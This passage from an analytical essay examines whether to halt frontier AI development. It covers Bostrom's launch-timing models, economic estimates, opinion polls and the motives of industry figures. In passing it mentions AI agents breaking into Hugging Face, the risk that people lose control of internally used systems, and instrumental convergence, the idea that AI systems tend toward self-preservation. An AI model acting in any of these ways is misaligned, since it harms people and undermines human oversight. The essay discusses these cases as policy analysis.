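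(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives a threshold of roughly 19%. Someone who starts with a 20% risk should then wait about eight months, while someone who starts with 15% should launch immediately.

Launching early makes sense if safety research progresses slowly, because people keep dying during a wait that achieves little. If research removes only 5% of the risk each year and the initial risk is 20%, the best choice in the model is not to wait at all. Launching early also makes sense if progress is fast, because a short wait removes most of the danger. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, 15 months are enough to reduce a 20% risk to about 1%. The longest waits are best at rates in between, when progress takes time but is fast enough to be worth waiting for. If the danger is extreme and research barely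 reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

This table, calculated from Bostrom's formulas, gives the best wait in years for someone who starts with a 20% risk.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Basic model | Future years discounted at 3% | Only 20 years of life to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
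| 90% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Discounting future years lengthens some of the waits, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries a launch might add much more than the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would also be far better, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Bostrom also tries a version in which people value extra years less when they already have many, which makes them somewhat more cautious but doesn't change the general picture.

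The size of the gain in lifespan makes a bigger difference. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life and research removes 10% of the risk annually, the best wait rises from eight months to almost eleven years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on radical life extension, because waiting would usually be better if the gain were only a few decades.

The basic model also overstates how many people die during a short wait. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5% and gives everyone the same chance of dying, but only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and most of those deaths are among the old. With the actual rate, the formula gives a best wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. That is somewhat too long, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the best wait would still be years rather than months.

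### A pause near the end

A more elaborate version of the model divides the wait into two periods. The first lasts until somebody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The second is a deliberate pause between building AGI and deploying it widely.

Bostrom thinks a pause is worth much more once AGI exists. Until then, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work. Afterwards, they can test the AGI itself and use it to help with their research. He expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then several years at roughly the old speed. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Sometimes it is even worth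 speeding up development to reach AGI sooner.

He also considers a case where nobody knows the true risk but researchers can test for it, and a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. People should then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. Such tests can show that a system is very dangerous, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

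On this view, halting frontier development now would be too early, because it would prolong the stage in which extra time helps least. There are two reasons an earlier halt could still be attractive. Amodei thinks current models already have enough faults and clues to make a year or two of study very valuable. If he is right, researchers could benefit from a pause before AGI arrives. The other reason is that Bostrom's models place all the danger from AI at the moment of launch, a simplification he acknowledges. If companies use their most capable systems internally to speed up research, as the AI Futures Project expects, people could lose control of one of those systems before the planned pause begins.

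Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and he lists many ways that a pause could go wrong. To recommend a policy, he would also have to compare a badly run pause with badly run development, and his models don't include that comparison.

### A year's delay in lives

A simpler calculation leaves out the 1,400 years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose AI would end all those deaths, and a one-year halt would postpone that by exactly a year. Counting only people already alive, the halt breaks even if it lowers the chance of human extinction by about 0.75 percentage points.

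The required reduction grows with the length of the halt, from about 1.5 percentage points for two years to at least 7.5 for ten. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4%, as in the earlier example, would justify a halt of about 16 months. Someone who puts the total risk at 2% could never justify a ten-year halt on this basis, since removing all of the risk would gain only two points, but someone who thinks a halt would remove 20 points could accept one lasting well over a decade.

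But the assumption that AI would end all deaths is very generous, because AI would have to prevent accidents, murders and wars as well as disease. If it prevented a third of deaths, a year's halt would need to lower the risk by only 0.25 points. The calculation also counts every death equally, even though people may lose very different amounts of life. If AI gave each dying patient ten more years, while extinction took 40 or more from the average person, the required reduction would be less than 0.2 points.

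It is also unclear whether the treatments would come soon. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Yet in his models, the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence is launched.

Even if the benefits arrive slowly, a halt may do just as much harm. If a cure would arrive 20 years after superintelligence, delaying superintelligence by a year would still delay the cure by a year, and the people who die in that year would miss it. A halt does less harm if some of the slow work can continue during it. Researchers could collect patient data, build laboratories and expand clinical trial capacity. They might also find some of the cures with existing AI or without AI.

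An early breakthrough against aging would change Bostrom's answer considerably. He imagines people becoming confident that, even without AGI, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Most of them could then expect to live for another 50 years, so it might make sense to spend those years making AI safer. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though the case for hurrying depends on that likelihood.

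### Growth, and the use of existing models

Some opponents of a pause make a similar argument about prosperity. They say AI could contribute more to prosperity than all other new technologies combined, so a pause is a larger sacrifice than it seems to supporters who welcome technology in general and see AI as one exception. In simple economic models, AI that can replace human workers raises the growth rate tenfold or more, because companies can build additional workers instead of waiting for people to be born and educated. AI would then produce nearly all improvements in living standards, and a halt would delay them.

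If that is right, a delay would be very expensive. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 10% larger after five years, while one that grows by 20% is two and a half times as large. The difference could lift many people out of poverty and pay for better health care. The economist Charles Jones has weighed these benefits against the risk of extinction. But the prediction of faster growth assumes AI that can replace workers generally, and growth was still average in May 2026, as Thompson observed.

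The comparison with electricity also supports the case for a halt. A halt to frontier development in 1880 would have stopped engineers from inventing better generators, but factory owners could still have bought the existing ones, and they needed nearly forty years to redesign their factories anyway. The normal-technology argument implies that AI will also take decades to change the economy. Anyone who accepts it should therefore expect a short halt, such as one year, to postpone only modest economic benefits, because companies would spend the time learning to use the models they already have.

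In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates what customers would give up if a leading AI company put safety research first. His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, the company would need another 18 months to build AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. In one alternative, the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. It puts any spare computing power into more safety research, so customers get nothing for the first two years. But they lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because the later services are worth much more. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

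Gan finds that if safety research is more productive, the company could do just seven and a half months of it at the start, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value. These figures are illustrative, because the 75% and many of the other inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan also counts only the value of services to customers, not the lives that better medicine might save.

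Customers might even gain at first from the simplest kind of halt, in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. In Gan's scenario, customers normally get 45% of it, and the value of their services rises with the square root of the amount. With all of it, they would get services worth about 50% more. Later they would be worse off than without a halt, because they would miss out on better models. This kind of halt also leaves no computing power for safety research, and existing models remain as dangerous as before.

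B should therefore include only what new models would add to the benefits of existing ones. During a halt, scientists could keep using AI to search for drugs, and doctors could keep learning when to trust it. This matters a good deal if most of the benefits come from using ordinary AI better, but little if the main benefit is a cure for ageing that only superintelligence could find.

### Whose interests count

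Bostrom's earlier work shows how much the answer depends on whether future people are counted. In 2003 he argued that even very long technological delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which is more than the number of people who die in a year. By that standard, a reduction that small would justify a one-year halt, whereas the calculation for existing people required 0.75 percentage points.

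A person can care about future generations without going nearly that far. Suppose someone thinks losing them all would be just as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. This doubles the loss from extinction, so the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's halt falls by half, to a little under 0.4 percentage points.

Some opponents of a pause reject arguments based on the enormous number of people who might one day exist, because those arguments give almost no weight to the eight billion people now alive. Others accept that the distant future matters but deny that human extinction would leave it empty. Unlike an asteroid, AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build a civilization of their own, and if they had feelings or preferences, their lives could have value too. A strict utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of who enjoys it, can't assume that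 a human future would be better. On this view, the usual case for delay depends on a special attachment to the human species.

People who make this argument agree that it would be terrible if AI killed everyone now alive. But if the loss is limited to those people, they say, the benefits AI could bring them deserve much more weight. They add that AI isn't the first technology to threaten what people regarded as the whole world. Farming destroyed many hunter-gatherer cultures, often violently, yet most people today are glad that it spread.

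This is a good objection to anyone who treats extinction by AI and extinction by asteroid as obviously the same. It doesn't show that AI systems would be conscious, or that a civilization built by systems that had killed their makers would be worth having. People may also care about their descendants, or about human art and customs, without making a mistake about morality. The people who now approve of farming are mostly descendants of farmers, so their approval is poor evidence that the hunter-gatherers should have accepted the danger.

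Häggström thinks Bostrom's narrow focus on living people is reckless. He calls Bostrom's statement that he is leaving future generations for later work a "deniability clause". He says it lets Bostrom answer objections by replying that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while politicians may take his conclusions literally. The charge is rather harsh, since Bostrom mentions existing people in his subtitle, states the assumption openly and repeats it in his conclusion. Still, a busy minister could easily forget that assumption and remember only the surgery comparison.

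Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that they certainly wouldn't answer 95%, and probably not even 1%. He cares about future generations himself, so an analysis that leaves them out also leaves out some of his own preferences. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another, but his argument covers only relatives who are already alive. He argues that old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people would accept an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake, so the two roughly cancel out.

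The most serious omission is consent, which Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and developing superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once. Häggström grants that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

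Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Someone with a year to live might welcome a gamble that a healthy 20-year-old should refuse, because the 20-year-old can wait for better odds. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as some moral theories recommend, the best launch date moves earlier. Assuming that years beyond a full life of about 70 add little would move it later, but Bostrom rejects that assumption because people might value those years highly if they were young and healthy again.

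A government that halted frontier development would also make dying patients wait for a possible cure, whether or not they consented. Many people nevertheless think killing someone is worse than failing to cure a disease. For them, a death caused by AI is worse than a death AI might have prevented, although calculations of lives and life expectancy count the two equally.

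## Who holds the view and what moves them

Nobody has properly counted the people who hold the moderate-risk view. A pollster would have to ask people both how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they would stop frontier development to prevent it. Most pollsters instead ask how worried people are about AI and how fast it should be developed. The results are a rough guide to opinion, but they suggest that researchers are less keen to slow down than the public is.

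### AI researchers

The best evidence on AI researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them several times since 2016. In autumn 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results. Katja Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future.

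| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of a rival getting ahead shouldn't have influenced them. Even so, only about 35% wanted slower progress, while 38% wanted it faster. Fewer than 5% chose "much slower", the option closest to a halt.

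Many researchers were still worried. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Since only 35% wanted slower progress, at least 35% wanted more safety research without a slowdown. This is probably the best estimate of how many researchers hold the moderate-risk view, but it is rough, because AI Impacts defined safety research broadly and someone could want more of it without fearing a catastrophe. Researchers also gave these answers almost three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The signatures on Pacing the Frontier can't show how much opinion has changed since then, because people chose whether to sign.

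*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they can't. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Their unfamiliarity may explain why they worry less, but people who find a danger implausible also have little reason to read about it.

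### The public

In a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% of American voters wanted AI development to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thought this showed a gap between elite and popular opinion. The researchers' answers from the same year support his view, although they were asked different questions.

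In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was too fast.

Very few Americans want to stop AI completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use them to harm others. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs. They wanted to slow AI down, which puts them close to people who hold the moderate-risk view and prefer pacing.

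That result probably understates support for a halt to frontier development, because stopping AI completely sounds like switching off the chatbots people already use. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wants a slowdown, says many people picture this when they hear "slow down AI". In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, most respondents wanted superintelligence delayed until scientists agree it is safe. Enforcing that condition would mean a moratorium, though people who want it enforced may not think of it as one.

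Wording can make a large difference even within a single poll. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Asked about slowing AI development, 55% called it a good thing and 13% a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Safety is easy to favour when the question doesn't mention delay. Asked whether it was more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly" or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead, so at least 18% of the sample must have put safety first without calling a slowdown a good thing.

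Support for caution is higher still when a question offers only two answers. In a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In another poll from that year, 77% thought companies should get AI right even if this meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The other option was to rush and risk mistakes, which hardly anyone would recommend. Neither question let people say the present speed is about right, as more than a quarter of the AP-NORC respondents did.

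In these questions, pollsters did not ask people to weigh a halt to frontier development against delayed medicines or a Chinese lead. The polls are therefore much clearer evidence that people support a slowdown than that they support or oppose a halt.

### Five opponents of a slowdown

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked companies to slow down, not stop. Anyone who rejected a slowdown presumably rejects a halt too. But the best-known opponents gave different reasons, and some don't think the risk is real.

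Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He therefore denies the extreme risk rather than thinking it modest. He calls concerns about AI safety legitimate, but he regards safety as an engineering problem that companies can solve under existing law. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end in 2030*, he says companies should go as fast as they can but never sell unsafe products. Nvidia's main business is supplying the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a halt to frontier development would hurt it directly. Demand for AI has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world.

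Huang also said that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse was "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had himself called such estimates a "wild guess". But if the evidence is too weak to support even the low end of Hinton's range, an estimate of zero is unsupported as well.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks each company already has enough reason to be careful. He said that companies would face "significant" liability if their models did harm, and that any lab that neglected alignment would fall behind (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Meta had delayed its Muse agent to strengthen its security without asking rivals to do the same. Someone with the moderate-risk view could make this argument, since it accepts that models can be dangerous.

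The argument that liability keeps companies careful is much less convincing for catastrophes than for ordinary harm. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. Liability can be expensive, but it comes after the harm. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so a disaster that costs ten times its value frightens its shareholders no more than one that bankrupts it. Competition can also make companies hide problems. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which concealed the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

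It isn't obvious what Zuckerberg stands to gain from his position. He says Meta devotes a "significant majority" of its computing power to products that serve users' immediate needs rather than to self-improving AI. If so, limits on self-improvement should hurt Meta less than its rivals. But he may worry that limits would protect whichever company is ahead when they take effect.

Amazon was more cautious. A spokesperson said models should be released only when they are ready and safe, but did not call for an industry slowdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Amazon's investments alone could have supported a prediction that it would take either side. Amazon (2026) put its cloud division's annual revenue from AI at over $15 billion early in the year, and it has committed to spending $220 billion on data centres.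 But it also owns a large part of Anthropic, whose chief executive started the dispute. The Daily Upside's *Amazon Suffers Untimely E-Commerce Slowdown* reports that many people expect Amazon to gain more than any other investor when Anthropic sells shares to the public.

Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, supports independent evaluations of AI models but objects to limits that the leading labs negotiate among themselves. He wrote that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective" (Asianet Newsable, 2026). In February he had announced that he would cut Block's workforce of about 10,000 by 40% and reorganize the company around AI tools (PJ Media, *Jack Dorsey Is Firing 40 Percent of His Workforce*, 2026). Block's shares rose 20%. Block benefits when AI suppliers compete to make their tools better and cheaper, so Dorsey has an interest in preventing a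 cartel among them. His objection wouldn't apply to limits that Congress set after hearing from everyone.

President Trump called the idea that AI could destroy the world a "hoax" and compared it with warnings about climate change. He therefore falls outside the moderate-risk view, which accepts that the risks are real. He wants to move fast mainly because of China, but he also says that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that he won't stifle its growth. That growth helps him politically, since data-centre construction is boosting the economy before the midterm elections. His position still carries some political risk, because 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI.

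### How much is known about the motives

Commercial interest is the easiest motive to suspect. Several major AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after Amodei's essay, so investors clearly thought a slowdown could be expensive. Shares in the security company CrowdStrike rose by nearly 14% on the following Monday. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, argues that slowing down wouldn't remove the danger because capable models are already available, an argument that also gives customers a reason to buy his products. The share prices show how much money is involved, but nobody seems to have measured whether it changed anyone's opinion. Amodei and Altman also run AI companies, yet they took the opposite side from Zuckerberg.

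National rivalry is easier to measure, at least among the public. Most respondents in the CBS survey thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. But in a poll by AP and NORC, about eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was a highly important goal for the government, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Most Americans seem to want to win the race but don't seem to consider it the most important goal. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the pollsters that she didn't understand why China's behaviour should stop Americans from being more humane about AI.

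In a December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Most of the public responds to this distrust by wanting the government to restrict AI, while Dorsey responds by opposing a slowdown that the companies design. People who distrust the government's judgment don't always oppose a slowdown either. Elon Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is safe to release, and would have competitors examine each other's models, yet he backs the slowdown.

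General optimism about technology probably matters too. In the CBS survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, which suggests that people's opinions about different effects of AI are partly linked. One optimist, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders that electricity took 40 years to transform the economy and that AI appears to be moving ten times faster. He may be right, but someone who believes this can't also rely on the normal-technology argument, which depends on AI spreading about as slowly as electricity did.

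Huang says the "track record" of people who predict disaster from AI is "literally horrible", and that their warnings do harm by scaring young people away from college. A bad record is a fair reason to discount a forecaster, but the record of extinction predictions can only contain failures, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Warnings of smaller catastrophes are a fairer test. We can only guess how many people reject a halt because they remember false alarms.

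Others want to put present harms first, as Gebru, Bender and Mitchell did in 2023. In a podcast interview in October 2026, Amazon's CEO, Jassy, said it was better to focus on cybersecurity than on more outlandish scenarios like AI destroying humanity, according to a Chinese summary in Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026). He warned that models now find many flaws that people had missed, and that companies must learn to repair them within minutes. Amazon sells computing services, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The public doesn't seem to think it has to choose, since about as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

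Some explanations of the view concern habits of mind, such as neglect of scale, rather than interests or values. In a 1992 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Somebody who treats human lives the same way will worry about as much over a disaster that kills a million people as over one that kills a billion.

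A study of attitudes to extinction is more relevant but harder to interpret. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction was the worst outcome, but they saw a bigger difference between peace and the 80% catastrophe than between that catastrophe and extinction. They may not have thought about all the people who would never be born. But someone with a person-affecting view, on which never being born is not a loss to anyone, would give the same answer after careful thought, because the deaths of 80% of humanity are a greater loss than the deaths of the remaining 20%.

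The other habit is to expect the future to resemble the past, as the Breakthrough Journal's essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* openly does. This rule of thumb is often right, and following it doesn't prove bias. Nobody appears to have tested whether opponents of a halt are more prone to either habit than its supporters. Supporters have their own habits, such as judging a danger by how easily they can imagine it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is losing his job, brought up the film *Terminator* when he discussed the AP-NORC poll and said "people relate to that".

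### The same charge against the other side

Critics soon questioned the motives of people who wanted to slow down. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told them to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with the leading labs, called them a cartel. Jensen Huang said they stressed security because they were about to sell security products. China's state-aligned Global Times wrote that Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese technology, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*.

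There is some reason to suspect that AI companies' warnings serve their commercial interests. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, in The Business Times, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wanted an antitrust exemption to let rivals coordinate, which established companies could use to keep newcomers out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules.

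Other facts suggest the opposite. In August, OpenAI stopped much of its development work for two weeks, and Altman later said it would be unwise for the company to go public in 2026. Both decisions were probably expensive. Huang's claim that the labs are "not asking for more laws" is also wrong about OpenAI. Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* reports that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements a few days before Amodei's essay. But an expensive decision can still be good business if it wins customers' trust or persuades governments to burden competitors.

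### From motive to truth

A person's motives affect how much weight their word deserves. Suppose you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and the head of a chip company tells you there is no danger. If he would say so 95% of the time when AI was safe and 90% of the time when it wasn't, your estimate should fall only to about 4.7%. Because of his interest, his assurance is almost no evidence of safety, but people often mistakenly treat it as evidence of danger.

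An AI company head who warns of danger seems to speak against his own interest, so his warning could be stronger evidence than other people's. If he would give it 30% of the time when the danger was real and only 10% of the time when it wasn't, hearing it should raise your estimate that the danger is real from 5% to about 14%. But if Huang is right that such warnings are good marketing, the executive might give one 25% of the time even when there was no danger, and your estimate should rise only to about 6%. His motives therefore matter to anyone relying on his word as evidence.

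People who profit from their beliefs about AI may have held those beliefs first, so the profit may not be the cause. Huang may think AI is safe because he sells chips for it, but someone who thought AI would kill everyone would be less likely to go into the chip business. Likewise, many people joined Anthropic because they were already worried about AI.

If people can check an argument themselves, they don't need to trust the person making it. Sacks says nothing prevents the companies from slowing down on their own. Rodriguez replies that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers. To decide between them, you need to know how much a company loses by slowing down alone, and you can't learn that from Sacks's job or Rodriguez's opinions. Zuckerberg's claim about liability can also be judged apart from his interests. It is weak when applied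 to catastrophes, and would be just as weak if someone with no shares in Meta had made it.

Outsiders, however, can't check many of the important facts. Only the companies know everything that happened in their internal tests, and they decide what to publish. A company that wants to keep training has a reason to play down a bad result, while one that wants rules for its rivals has a reason to exaggerate it. Independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees would make the public less dependent on the companies' own accounts. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley doesn't want the evaluators to be people the companies know, and other critics say Anthropic has too many ties to METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofit groups Amodei mentioned. This objection is serious because outsiders who can't repeat the tests would have to take the evaluators' word for the results.

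## The argument that even a small chance of catastrophe is too much

People who want stronger caution reply to the moderate-risk view with an argument that doesn't depend on the companies' secrets: someone can accept a low estimate of the danger and still favour a halt. Lukas Gloor made this point in a June 2024 forum post, *AI pause can be the best course of action*. He writes that a five-year pause would clearly be good if it cut the chance of ruin from 5% to 4%, even though some people would die preventable deaths in the meantime. Gloor himself puts the risk at 70%, but he complains that people argue about whether it is that high when they should also ask whether a pause would reduce it. He thinks it is a mistake to believe that a pause makes sense only when the risk is above 50%.

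Gloor is right about the 50%, but his own example is less clear than he says. If AI would end all deaths, a five-year pause would have to lower the risk by about 3.75 percentage points to save more living people than would die because of the delay. His one-point reduction is enough only if AI would prevent fewer than about a quarter of deaths, or if losing all future generations is nearly three times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Many people would accept at least one of those conditions.

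A commenter replied that even at a 5% risk, he wouldn't support a pause movement yet. He imagined a huge campaign failing to stop the release of GPT-5, nothing terrible happening, and the same thing repeating with GPT-6 and GPT-7. By the time a dangerous system arrived, nobody would take the idea of a pause seriously. Gloor agreed that timing matters. The worry has less force now that campaigners can point to the break-in at Hugging Face, though people may forget that incident if several years pass without a worse one.

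### The size of the loss

A small risk of death for everyone is very serious even if you count only people alive today. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the United States produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by staying at home and spending less, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

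Some supporters of a halt go further and count everyone who might ever live. Critics answer that tiny probabilities can then justify anything. Suppose the future could hold ten million billion people. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving that future is worth ten million lives on average, so by this reasoning a government should prefer it to saving nine million people for certain. One can also easily imagine a one-in-a-billion story for the opposite policy, such as a halt that leaves humanity without the technology to stop some later plague. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists, however unlikely that is, because the reward could be infinite.

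Bengio replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the comparison fails because the probabilities aren't tiny. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. Bengio adds that the losses don't have to be infinite either, since AI could do unacceptable damage well short of extinction.

This is a good answer for anyone who accepts a figure near 5%. But a decision about a halt should depend on how much the halt would reduce the risk, which could be tiny even if the risk itself is not. If one country's law would lower the risk by only 1 in 100,000, it would save 80,000 living people on average. Far more people than that might die during a year's delay, so the law's supporters would have to count future generations to justify it after all.

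The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the future is as large as this argument requires. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple case in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century. If that risk is 20%, humanity can expect to last about five centuries. Halving the risk for this century cuts it by ten percentage points, which is worth 10% of five centuries, or half a century. If the risk is only 2%, humanity can expect to last about fifty centuries, but halving it for this century cuts it by just one point, which is worth 1% of fifty centuries, again half a century. In this case, eliminating the risk for one century is never worth more than one extra century of human life, however high the risk is, so the benefit is large but not astronomical.

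The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", and that the risk will fall sharply if people get through it. If each later century carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, humanity can expect to last another 10,000 centuries after that, so cutting the present risk by one percentage point adds a hundred centuries on average. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall very low and stay there, and he finds the usual reasons for expecting this, such as the settlement of other planets, too weak. Even in a time of perils, a halt might not be the best response. Jones notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who think we may be in one, suggest that it could be best to speed up growth and get through it sooner.

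Thorstad's criticism works against people who say that any reduction in risk, however small, outweighs everything else. It doesn't affect the argument based on saving people who are already alive, because reducing the risk by one percentage point still saves 80 million of them on average.

### A mistake nobody could correct

A government can lift a halt that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can undo extinction. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if some of its harms are irreversible.

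Waiting helps most if people learn something in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor compared misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until further measurements settled the matter, but this comparison supports waiting more than they intended. Suppose there is a 2% chance today that a planned AI system would kill everyone, and a year of research could settle whether it would. Waiting that year would remove two percentage points of risk, well over the 0.75 points needed to make up for the delay even if AI would end all deaths.

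Astronomers can study an asteroid without bringing it closer, but AI researchers learn most about dangerous systems by studying systems that resemble them. If a halt stopped them from training such systems, they might learn very little in a year.

The claim that "we can always restart" after a halt is only partly true, because some of the harm from a halt is also permanent. Patients who die during a year's delay can't be brought back, even if the economy later catches up. Gloor also acknowledges that a pause might be politically hard to end after researchers had solved the problem. Extinction is still worse than either, because nobody would be left to recover.

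### Burden of proof and consent

Bengio thinks people who say there is nothing to worry about should have to provide very strong evidence. He writes that they can't offer a reliable method for controlling even today's general-purpose systems, let alone show that it would work on a system smarter than its developers. Many of their arguments strike him as the intuitions of people who feel certain.

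Bengio disagrees with people who would ignore existential risk because nobody can measure it. He accepts that nobody has models of AI's future like the ones scientists use for the climate. The only numbers available come from experts' judgment, and he wouldn't base policy on those alone, but he thinks they are a useful signal. He also thinks people can reason about a danger without measuring it. They can ask what would happen if someone built a superintelligence with harmful goals, and whether anyone knows how to prevent that. In his view, anyone who can't answer should invest in finding out quickly, because laws and treaties take years and nobody knows how much time is left.

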